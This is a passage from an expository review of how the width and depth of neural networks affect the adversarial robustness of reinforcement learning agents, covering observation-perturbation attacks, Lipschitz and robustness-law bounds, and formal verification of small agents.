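# Neural network depth, width and the adversarial robustness of reinforcement learning agents

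## Network size, attacks and fitting in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects reward. In most current agents, a neural network chooses the actions. An attacker can often make the network choose badly by making small, well-chosen changes to its input. An agent's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps collecting reward under such attacks. A larger network could be more robust because it can represent a more careful response to its input, or less robust because it has more weights through which a small change can grow. Few researchers have varied the number of layers and the number of units per layer separately in reinforcement learning and then attacked the resulting agents, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

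### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment responds with a reward (often zero) and a new state. The policy π maps observations to actions or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is its total reward. Formal definitions usually multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training gradually adjusts the policy network's weights to make actions that preceded high returns more probable.

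A reinforcement learning agent isn't told which actions were correct. A simulated spacecraft that crashes after 300 steps gets a bad score, but the score doesn't show which ten steps caused the crash. Many algorithms deal with this by training two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates future reward, either from a state, V(s), or from taking a given action in a state, Q(s, a). If the reward for an action plus the critic's estimate for the new state exceeds the critic's estimate for the old state, the action did better than expected, and the algorithm makes that action more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms, works this way. A deep Q-network (DQN) has no separate actor. It learns Q(s, a) and takes the action with the highest value.

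In an actor-critic agent, "network size" can refer to the actor or the critic. The actor's size limits what the trained policy can represent. The critic's size affects the policy only through the quality of its estimates during training, because only the actor chooses actions afterwards.

### Width, depth and the number of weights

Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so a network with n inputs, m outputs and d hidden layers of width w has nw + (d − 1)w² + wm weights. A network for LunarLander, a simulated landing task on which *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested attacks on several kinds of agent, can have eight inputs and four outputs. With two hidden layers of 32 units, it has 8 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 4 = 1,408 weights, or 1,476 parameters with one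 bias (an added constant) per unit. With six hidden layers of 256 units, it has 8 × 256 + 5 × 256² + 256 × 4 = 330,752 weights, about 235 times as many, or 332,292 parameters with biases.

Most of the growth comes from width, because the formula squares w. Increasing only the width, to two layers of 256 units, gives 68,608 weights, whereas increasing only the depth, to six layers of 32, gives 5,504. Parameter count is only a rough proxy for capacity, which is the range of functions that a network can represent and learn. Seventeen layers of 64 units have 66,304 weights, nearly the same as two layers of 256, but the deep, narrow network is usually much harder to train. If an experimenter changes width and depth together when comparing a small network with a large one, the result cannot show which of them mattered.

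### The attacker's problem

The standard model of an attack on an agent's input comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual formal description of a task by its states S, actions A, rewards R, transition probabilities p and discount γ. For every state s, it adds a set B(s) of observations that an attacker may show the agent in place of s. The result is a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. An attacker is a function ν that assigns to each state s an observation ν(s) in B(s). The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment moves on from the true s. For example, a one-metre error in a car's GPS reading doesn't change where the car is, but it can make the car turn at the wrong moment.

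In their experiments B(s) holds every observation in which no single number differs from the true one by more than ε. For a fixed policy π the attacker's problem is then:

minimise over ν: E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], subject to ‖ν(s) − s‖∞ ≤ ε for every state s,

where each action comes from π(· | ν(sₜ)), each new state comes from p(· | sₜ, aₜ), and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute change in any one input. A value of ε means something only relative to the scale of the observations: Zhang and colleagues used 1/255 for game pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.075 for the normalised readings of a simulated hopping robot. They also proved a bound on the lost reward in terms of how far the action probabilities can shift within B(s).

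Researchers still use this model. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, stress that the attacker knows the true state and, in the strongest attacks, the agent's action values, while the agent has only the altered observation.

Some of the damage from attacks does not come from the network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world in which the policy was an exact table rather than a neural network, and let an attacker shift the agent's observed position by one cell. The policy was optimal without an attacker, but under attack the agent repeatedly walked into a trap. Changing the network's size may reduce approximation errors, but it cannot help where neighbouring observations require opposite actions,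 at least while the agent acts on one observation at a time.

### From random noise to trained attackers

Random noise is the weakest attack because it isn't designed to mislead the network. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) added random noise to the frames of the video game Pong. Their agent tolerated noise of up to 0.02 on the pixel scale but played badly from 0.05 upwards. Perturbations computed from the network's gradient defeated the same agent at around 0.001.

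The fast gradient sign method came from work on image classifiers. It computes how a loss J changes with each input number and moves every number by ε in the direction that increases J, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ). For a policy, J measures how far the output departs from the agent's preferred action. A linear function of n inputs with weights of equal size m shows why the direction matters. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total is about εm√n. The gradient method's change is therefore larger by a factor of about √n, which is 168 for a stack of four 84 × 84 game frames (n = 28,224) and less than three for the eight inputs of LunarLander. Tolerance of random noise is thus poor evidence of robustness, and it becomes weaker evidence as the number of inputs grows.

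The first demonstrations of adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents date from 2017. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) credit Behzadan and Munir with showing that DQN agents are vulnerable. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) ran a broader test in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms and attacked every frame. In many cases a perturbation of ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more, although a change that small is lost when the frame is stored as an 8-bit image. Perturbations computed on one network also harmed others trained separately for the same game, so the attacker did not need the victim's weights. DQN agents were the most vulnerable. Because all the agents shared one architecture, the study does not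 show how network size affects robustness.

Ordinary agents remain vulnerable. In 2026 tests by Mohan and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method reduced a DQN agent's LunarLander return by about a fifth, averaged over values of ε up to 0.05. An iterated version of the attack reduced the return of an agent trained with soft actor-critic, another actor-critic algorithm, by about two fifths. The same attacks had almost no effect on a simulated motorway.

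Later attacks use better objectives. The maximal action difference attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches B(s) for the observation that moves the action distribution furthest from the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). It does not measure whether the new action is harmful. Critic-guided attacks search for an observation that triggers the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state, but a critic left over from training may be inaccurate. PPO's critic also estimates only V(s), so it gives the value of being in the false state, while the attacker needs the value of taking the resulting action in the true state. Robust Sarsa, from the same 2020 paper, avoids these problems by training a new Q-function for the frozen policy, with a penalty that keeps its estimates steady under small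 changes of action.

The strongest approach trains the attacker itself by reinforcement learning. Once the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions are perturbations and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. It can plan over a whole episode, and it needs no access to the agent's weights. Zhang and colleagues compared all of these in 2021 on undefended PPO agents in four simulated robot tasks, with these mean returns over 50 episodes:

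| Task and ε | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Critic from training | Robust Sarsa | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 1,464 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 3,424 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 4,934 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 5,761 | 489 | −660 |

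The negative returns come from robots that the attacker tricked into moving backwards. Attacks guided by the leftover critic did less damage than attacks guided by plain action difference in every task, and less than random noise in two, so a critic is the better guide only when the critic is good. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) proves that the two approaches, pushing the action distribution away from the original and minimising the expected action value, give equivalent perturbations when the policy is optimal. Trained attackers have also improved. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a trained component sets the direction in which to push the policy, and a gradient step finds the observation that does it. This combination beat earlier attacks on Atari games and simulated robots.

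Robustness can vary widely between agents of the same kind. The action-difference attack cut the Walker2d agent's return by 36% in the 2021 comparison, but cut the PPO agent's return by only about 3% in the 2020 paper, on the same task with the same ε. Because of this variation, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per setting and reported the one with median robustness. Any attack also gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return. A large network may appear to withstand a gradient attack only because its gradients were of little use to the attacker.

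### Wrong actions that compound, and opponents as attackers

An agent's action affects what it observes next, so one mistake can lead it into situations that it rarely met in training, where it makes more mistakes, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding of errors along trajectories as a recurring difference from supervised learning. Long episodes also give an attack more chances to succeed. If an attack has an independent 1% chance of changing the action at each step, a 300-step episode has only about a 5% chance of containing no changed actions.

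Most changed actions do no harm, however, so a good attacker targets the few that do. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) give an example from Pong in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Perturbing the input while the ball is far from the paddle does not affect the score, but perturbing it as the ball arrives flips the action from up to down and loses the point. They attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another. Across five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking every frame, with a quarter of the interventions. Kos and Song instead timed their attack by the critic's value estimate. About 120 perturbations per episode were very effective when timed this way, while 125 at regular intervals achieved little.

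Unlike these attackers, which edit the agent's input, an adversarial policy controls an opponent in a shared environment and is trained to make a given agent lose. Only the rules of the environment limit what the opponent can do, so there is no ε in this setting. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against copies of their rivals. In a game where a runner must get past a blocker, the adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell into contorted positions on the ground and won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so it had been losing because of what it observed.

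### Underfitting and overfitting

A network underfits when it fails to learn even its training task well. It may have too little capacity, or the optimisation may fail to find good weights even with enough capacity. The return is low in both cases. A six-layer network that trains badly can score below a two-layer network that it could in principle imitate.

Overfitting means doing well on the training data and worse on anything new. A classifier can overfit to its dataset, and a reinforcement learning agent can overfit to its training levels. For example, an agent that practises on a fixed set of mazes may memorise a route through each and learn little about mazes in general. An agent can also overfit to early or replayed data. A DQN stores its past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. At first, the buffer holds little except transitions from the agent's early,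 unskilled play. A network that trains on these many times can fit them so closely that it learns slowly from the better data that come later.

Third, an agent can overfit to its training adversary. After Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the adversarial blocker, that blocker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining. The retrained runner could also no longer play well against the normal blocker.

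In the textbook account, a larger classifier has lower error on its training data, while its error on new data falls at first and then rises as the network begins to memorise. (In very large networks, the error on new data often falls again, even in image classification.) This account assumes that every network learns from the same examples with the same correct answers, and a reinforcement learner has neither. It gathers its own data, and as Huang and colleagues point out, even its random initial weights affect which states and actions it encounters. Suppose a small network never learns to hover in LunarLander, while a larger one reaches the landing pad. The small network's data consist of crashes, whereas the larger one collects data about touching down, so any gap between them reflects both capacity and experience.

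The training targets also change as the network learns. A DQN trains towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which includes the network's own current estimate for the next state, so a network with more capacity may only fit its early mistakes more closely. Return also isn't an average of the network's errors, because a policy can be wrong in thousands of states without harm and lose everything through a mistake in one. A plot of return against network size may therefore show no clear minimum or maximum.

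### Clean return, new environments and return under attack

There are three ways to measure whether a bigger network makes a better agent. Clean return is the agent's return on its training task with no attacker. Performance in new environments is how well the agent does on levels or against opponents that it has not met, but that nobody selected to hurt it. Robust return is the agent's return while an attacker searches for its weaknesses.

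An agent with a higher clean return can do worse under attack. In HalfCheetah, the undefended PPO agent of Zhang and colleagues had a clean return of 7,117 and a worst return under attack of −660. An agent trained with a penalty on changes of action within B(s) scored 3,632 clean and 3,028 under the worst attack. Coping with novelty does not guarantee robustness to attack either. In the work of Gleave and colleagues, unfamiliar opponents that moved at random or lay limp beat the runner less than 1% of the time.

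Robust return depends on the rule for choosing actions as well as on the network. Venkatesh and colleagues kept the learned action values and changed only this rule. Instead of taking the action with the highest value, the agent took the one with the best worst-case value over the states it might really be in. Most of the protection came from the new rule, but on one of their grid worlds it made the agent overly cautious when no attacker was present.

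The ratio of attacked to clean return can also mislead. The PPO agent of Mohan and colleagues never learned LunarLander well, with a best average reward of 122.5 against 273.4 for DQN, and under attack its score rose to between 1.28 and 1.47 times its clean level. They warn against reading this as robustness, since small perturbations sometimes act as helpful noise for a weak policy. In a comparison of network sizes, the smallest network is the most likely to produce such an agent, and the ratio would overstate its robustness.

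## What theory predicts about width, depth and sensitivity

A trained network's weights limit how far a small change in the input can move the output. The usual measure of this limit is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. If an attacker moves the observation by a distance of at most ε, the output moves by at most Lε. Most of the theory uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, whereas the attacks described so far cap the change in each number separately. A cap of ε on each of n numbers allows a Euclidean change of up to ε√n, which is 2.8ε for LunarLander's eight inputs and 168ε for a stack of game frames.

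Computing L exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers work with upper bounds. Some of these bounds suggest that size is harmful, but other theorems suggest that a network must be large to be smooth.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

Each layer of a fully connected network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds biases and applies an activation function to every unit. The biases cancel when two inputs x and y go through the same layer, because (Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y). The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, so the two results are at most ‖W‖₂ times as far apart as x and y were. Common activation functions such as tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never move two numbers further apart. The stretching factors of successive layers therefore multiply, and for a network with k weight matrices:

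L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖Wₖ‖₂

A network with two hidden layers has three weight matrices, and one with six hidden layers has seven. If every matrix has a norm of 1.2, the bound is 1.2³ = 1.73 for the shallower network and 1.2⁷ = 3.58 for the deeper one. If every norm is 0.8, the bounds are 0.51 and 0.21, so the deeper network has the lower bound. Adding layers therefore raises the bound when the norms are above 1 and lowers it when they are below 1.

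The bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, so it is exact only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Without activation functions, the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so L is 1, but the product of their norms is 100.

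In random networks, the product of norms can grow much faster with depth than the true Lipschitz constant. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true constant is of order √(n ln(eD)) for sufficiently wide, untrained networks with n inputs, one output, D hidden layers and no biases. Going from two hidden layers to six raises this expression by a factor of about 1.3, but raises the product of norms by a factor of 64. The result doesn't cover trained networks, and it requires a width of order nD⁶ ln(eD), which is about a million units for eight inputs and six layers, so it doesn't apply to the networks that most agents use.

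### How width enters the bound

Width affects the product only through the norms. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) uses the standard result that a random matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ has a spectral norm close to σ(√inputs + √outputs). Programmers usually make σ smaller for layers with more inputs, so that signals keep a steady size. With σ² = 1/w, a square layer with w inputs and w outputs has a norm of about (1/√w) × 2√w = 2, whether w is 32 or 2,048. With σ² = 2/w, known as He initialisation, the norm is about 2.83 at any width.

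Width has some effect because the first and last layers aren't square. In a LunarLander network under He initialisation, widening the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units raises the first layer's norm from about 4.2 to 9.4 and lowers the last layer's from about 1.9 to 1.6. With two hidden layers, the product of the layer norms rises from about 23 to 42. Adding four hidden layers at either width multiplies that product by about 2.83⁴ ≈ 64.

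Training can change how a layer's norm depends on width. Yang and colleagues wanted the spectral norms of both the weights and each update to be proportional to √(outputs/inputs), which is constant for a square layer. They showed that standard scaling rules fail this condition, so a layer whose norm did not depend on width at the start may come to depend on it during training. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, also point out that gradient steps can enlarge an agent's weight norms. The norms of the finished policy therefore need to be measured, because a bound computed at initialisation may not hold after training.

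Because the spectral norm can be awkward to work with, Pedley and colleagues replace it with the smaller of two larger quantities, one of which is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a random square layer, both quantities grow roughly as the square root of the width. Under He initialisation, the Frobenius norm is 8 at width 32 and 22.6 at width 256, while the spectral norm stays near 2.83. A bound based on these quantities would therefore make the wider network look much less robust even if the two networks were equally sensitive.

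### From sensitivity to lost reward

A change in the network's output matters only if it costs the agent reward. For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be the expected discounted return from state s without an attacker, and Ṽ(s) the same quantity under the strongest attacker in the SA-MDP. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ ∈ B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

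where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × Rmax.

Rmax is the largest absolute reward for one step. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If a perturbation lowers the probability of firing the main engine from 0.70 to 0.65 and raises that of doing nothing by the same amount, the distance is 0.05. The proof assumes that the attacker's perturbation depends only on the current state and follows a rule that doesn't change over time.

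Pedley and colleagues connect this theorem to the network's weights. A policy with discrete actions usually turns the network's scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and the probabilities can't change much unless the scores do. They bound the total variation distance by cLε, where c is a sensitivity factor that they set at 1/4 for softmax. The whole chain is then:

greatest loss of value ≤ α × c × L × ε

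The product of norms can stand in for L, and so a deeper network with norms above 1 gets a weaker guarantee.

The guarantee is true but can be too loose to rule out any possible loss. With a discount γ of 0.99, a sensitivity factor of 1/4, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an ε of 0.05, γ/(1 − γ)² = 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so α = 2 × 9,901 = 19,802 Rmax. Multiplying α by 1/4, 1 and 0.05 gives an upper bound on the loss of about 247.5 Rmax. But a discounted return always lies between −Rmax/(1 − 0.99) = −100 Rmax and 100 Rmax, so no attack on any policy can reduce the return by more than 200 Rmax.

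Even this figure is slightly too favourable because it uses a factor of 1/4, the steepest slope of the curve that turns a single score into a probability. That factor is correct for a network with two actions and one output. If each action has its own score, an attacker can raise one score while lowering another. The correct factor for Euclidean distance is then √2/4, which makes the allowed loss about 350 times the maximum reward.

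The bound is loose mostly because the horizon is long. As γ approaches 1, α grows as 1/(1 − γ)², while the greatest possible loss grows only as 1/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.9 and the original factor of 1/4, the same calculation limits the loss to 2.3 times the maximum reward, which is a useful guarantee because the loss could otherwise reach 20 times the maximum reward. With a discount of 0.99, the bound is below the greatest possible loss only if no permitted perturbation can shift the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point.

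A bound like this can still rank networks, though the ranking may not match that of their actual losses, because the product of norms may overstate one network's sensitivity far more than another's. With the earlier norms of 1.2 and a factor of 1/4, the bound on the loss is 428 times the maximum reward for two hidden layers and 887 times for six. The shallower network has the better guarantee, but both figures exceed 200, so neither gives any information about the loss an attack would cause. Pedley and colleagues also derive a local version, which replaces the global constant with the rate at which the output changes around a particular state. This version is often much tighter and closer to what an attacker can exploit in the states the agent visits.

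### Why a smooth fit may need a large network

The bounds so far take the weights as given. Other results start from the data and give the network size needed to fit them smoothly. A model with about n parameters can usually fit n examples exactly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant takes about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension.

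Their theorem concerns any model whose average squared error on the training data falls below the noise level σ², the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs can't explain. If the error is below σ² by a margin δ, then, apart from logarithmic factors,

L ≥ (δ/σ) × √(nd/p).

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any function with a small Lipschitz constant take nearly the same value at almost every random input. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 at random. A smooth function can't be near +1 at many random inputs and near −1 at many others, so the chance that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights of limited size can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which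 is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives the law, which says that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a network of about 10,000 parameters might fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant would be of order √100 = 10. Reducing it to order 1 would take about a million parameters. Increasing p from n to nd reduces the lower limit on L by a factor of √d, which is less than three for LunarLander's eight inputs but 168 for a stack of game frames if every pixel counts as a dimension. The factor for game frames would be smaller in practice, because real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

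Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. There, the accuracy under attack of classifiers trained to resist attacks rose from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at three million. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robustness requires between one and ten million parameters. They call this comparison highly speculative because it requires guesses about both the dimension and the noise.

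The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- That distribution satisfies isoperimetry, or is a mixture of distributions that do.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits some of it.
- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large.

Later work has relaxed several of the law's assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law, but *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer networks with activation functions such as ReLU obey it, up to a logarithmic factor, even with unlimited weights. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, which need about nd parameters to combine low training error with predictions that are confident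 relative to their sensitivity. *Does Order Matter* (2026) surveys other extensions, which cover many of the losses that classifiers use.

The isoperimetry assumption has been harder to remove. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removed it for inputs confined to a bounded region. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) explains that the lower limit is then of order √(n/p), without the factor of d that made smoothness require so many parameters. Peter keeps the original limit under a weaker condition than isoperimetry, but only if the network is not too large for its data. Beyond that size, the lower limit falls faster as parameters are added, and Peter constructs an example in which this faster fall occurs.

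The law sets only a minimum on sensitivity. It does not guarantee that larger networks are more robust, though it is often read that way. Extra parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may not find it. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on a simple kind of network, with fixed random hidden weights, that remains sensitive however many parameters it has. The law also does not constrain a small network that does not fit the noise, for instance because training stopped once the error reached the noise level. According to Bubeck and Sellke, the law still applies to a small network trained to copy a large one, unless the large network is exponentially large.

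The law depends only on the total number of parameters, so it sets nearly the same minimum for seventeen layers of 64 units as for two layers of 256. The product of norms, however, is very different for the two networks.

### Width, depth and initialisation under random perturbations

In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) analyze width and depth separately to explain why some theorems show that size helps robustness and others that it hurts. Two analyses from 2021 had concluded that sensitivity grows as the square root of the width and increases with depth.

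Zhu and colleagues measure average robustness. They draw an input x from the data and a perturbed input x̂ at random from a ball of radius ε around it, and calculate how far the output moves to a first approximation, ∇f(x)·(x̂ − x). Averaging the size of this change over inputs, perturbations and random initial weights gives a quantity that they call perturbation stability, although a larger value means a less robust network. For a network with k weight matrices, width w, d inputs and o outputs under He initialisation, they prove that this quantity divided by ε is at most of order

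√(k³w/d) × exp(−w/k³) + √(o/d).

As width grows, the square root in the first term rises and the exponential falls, so the bound gets worse at first, then improves and levels off at √(o/d). The bound is worst at a width of k³/2, which is about 14 units for two hidden layers and 172 for six. These widths are rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but they show how the effect of width can depend on depth. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units is already past the worst width, so widening it to 256 improves its bound. With six hidden layers, the same change passes the worst width, but the bound is still worse at 256 than at 32.

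The effect of depth depends on the initial scale of the weights. Under He initialisation, the bound grows as a power of depth. LeCun initialisation halves the variance of the weights, which multiplies the bound by a further 0.71 for each additional layer, so deeper networks should be more robust. However, they also become hard to train, because ReLU discards about half of the signal's energy at each layer and LeCun initialisation does not compensate, so the signal fades with depth. With an initial scale larger than He's, the bound grows exponentially with depth. The product of norms behaves in much the same way, because each layer's effect on the signal compounds with depth.

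Most of these results assume "lazy" training, in which the network fits its data while its weights barely move from their initial values. For training in which the weights move a lot, Zhu and colleagues' only theorem covers two-layer networks early in training, starting from very small weights. In that case, more width always helps. They tested the predictions on image classifiers, using fully connected networks with two to ten layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer. On MNIST, under lazy training, perturbation stability first rose and then fell with width at every depth. It rose with depth under He initialisation and fell with depth under LeCun initialisation, as the theory predicts.

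The measure is relevant to attacks even though random perturbations are much weaker than chosen ones. For a network with one output and a small ε, the average effect of a random perturbation and the effect of the best perturbation at the same input are both proportional to the length of the gradient. Their ratio depends only on the number of input dimensions, so two networks would rank the same way under both if each had a gradient of the same length at every input. The rankings can differ when a network is steady at most inputs and very sensitive at a few, because an attacker looks for those few while the average mostly reflects the rest.

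The theories make conflicting predictions for the same networks. The table applies them to four LunarLander networks under He initialisation. The product of norms and the random-perturbation bound are both upper limits on sensitivity, and the random-perturbation bound is shown without its constants. The last column gives the universal law's lower limit on sensitivity relative to that of the smallest network, for the same data and fit.

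| Hidden layers × width | Weights | Product of norms | Random-perturbation bound | Relative lower limit from the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 1,408 | 23 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 2 × 256 | 68,608 | 42 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 6 × 32 | 5,504 | 1,470 | 34 | 0.51 |
| 6 × 256 | 330,752 | 2,711 | 50 | 0.07 |

The largest network has the worst upper limits and the best lower limit, and its true sensitivity can lie anywhere between them. Widening the shallow network worsens one upper limit, the product of norms, but improves the other, the random-perturbation bound. Both upper limits give weaker guarantees for the six-layer networks.

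### Agents that gather their own data

The product-of-norms bound and the SA-MDP bound apply to any frozen policy, regardless of how its weights were obtained. The results of Bubeck and Sellke and of Zhu and colleagues depend on how a network fits its data and carry over less well to reinforcement learning.

The universal law concerns a network that fits noisy labels, but an actor has no labels. It adjusts its action probabilities according to how well actions turned out, so it has no training error that could fall below a noise level. The law applies better to a critic, which learns to predict numbers. But in PPO the critic is not used to choose actions after training, so its smoothness does not directly protect the agent. In a DQN, the network that predicts values also chooses the actions, so the law would matter more there if its assumptions held.

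One of those assumptions is that the examples are independent. Successive states in an episode are closely related, and as the policy improves it visits different states, so no fixed distribution exists during training. Peter describes a companion manuscript that partly deals with the dependence between states. It shows that the law still holds when the inputs come from a stationary Markov process, as the states visited by a frozen policy can, provided that the labels are independent of one another given the whole trajectory. A critic's targets don't meet this condition in a useful way, because the target r + γV(s′) includes the value of the next state, which is itself part of the trajectory. Knowing the trajectory therefore removes much or all of the apparent noise that the proof needs in the target.

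A critic's targets change during training, so the noise level of its data isn't fixed. The isoperimetry assumption is also doubtful, because a competent agent may spend most of its time in a narrow set of states, such as the usual stages of a landing.

The law also doesn't apply when there is so much data that the network can't fit the noise in it. Pedley and colleagues trained PPO agents for 50 million steps, using an actor and a critic that each had two hidden layers of 256 units. For the hopping robot, which has 11 input readings, each network has about 70,000 weights. If every step counted as a separate example, the critic would have about 700 examples per weight and could fit very little of the noise. An agent that trains many times on a small replay buffer is closer to the situation the law describes.

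Zhu and colleagues assume a fixed training set, inputs of unit length and, for most of their results, weights that stay near their initial values. An agent's observations can vary in length unless the programmer rescales them, and changing training targets can keep moving the weights away from their initial values. Wide networks may still train lazily for a time, with weights that stay near those values, but none of these theorems guarantees this for an agent.

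Theory about reinforcement learning agents has concentrated on whether a robust policy exists and whether training finds it. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the ordinary optimal policy gets no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random ignores its observations, so the attack doesn't reduce its reward. They also prove that in some tasks no policy is best in every state under the strongest attack, so a larger network can't provide one in those tasks.

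*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies a more favourable case, in which the attacker may use only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. An optimal robust policy then exists and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy. However, policy-gradient training, which improves a policy in small steps, usually ends at a different policy. Ordinary training tends to produce policies that earn high returns without an attack but are easily broken by one, while training against the strongest attacker tends to produce robust policies with low returns. In HalfCheetah, the ordinary agent scored 5,048 without an attack and −213 under the worst attack, while the agent trained against an attacker scored 1,412 without an attack and 1,079 under the worst one.

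They found the same conflict in a task with two states and two actions, where lack of capacity can't explain the failure because the policy was a small table of probabilities that could represent the best answer exactly. The strongest attacker creates additional points where small changes stop improving the policy, and training gets stuck at them. In larger tasks, a low return under adversarial training could therefore mean that the network is too small or that training got stuck, and a comparison of network sizes has to distinguish these causes. Pedley and colleagues use the product of norms to study removing weights from a policy, but neither they nor Li and colleagues prove how the robustness of a trained agent changes with width or depth.

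## Counting unsafe inputs in small agents by formal verification

Theory leaves a wide gap between the upper and lower limits on a network's sensitivity, but formal verification can examine small trained agents more directly. A verifier is a program that proves whether a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range, whereas ordinary testing tries only a sample. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used verifiers to compare agents of four sizes, and found that larger networks broke safety rules on a larger share of their possible inputs. They treated size as a single quantity, but some of their networks differ only in width and some only in depth, so the results are also evidence about the separate effects of each.

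### The Adversarial Rate and how to compute it

The Adversarial Rate is the percentage of the input domain on which the agent chooses an action that a safety rule forbids. A typical rule is that a robot must not move towards an obstacle right beside it. The definition involves no attacker and no ε, because it covers unsafe inputs anywhere in the domain, not only those close to a state that the agent visits.

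*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) introduced ProVe, the main program behind these measurements. ProVe uses interval propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. At each unit, it computes the lowest and highest results that the incoming ranges allow. A positive weight keeps the ends of a range in order, a negative weight swaps them, and ReLU raises any negative end to zero. This gives each action a range that is certain to contain its true score. If the forbidden action's range lies entirely below another action's, the agent never chooses it in that part of the domain. If it lies entirely above all the others, the agent always chooses it there. If the ranges overlap, ProVe splits the inputs into two smaller ranges and repeats the calculation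 on each.

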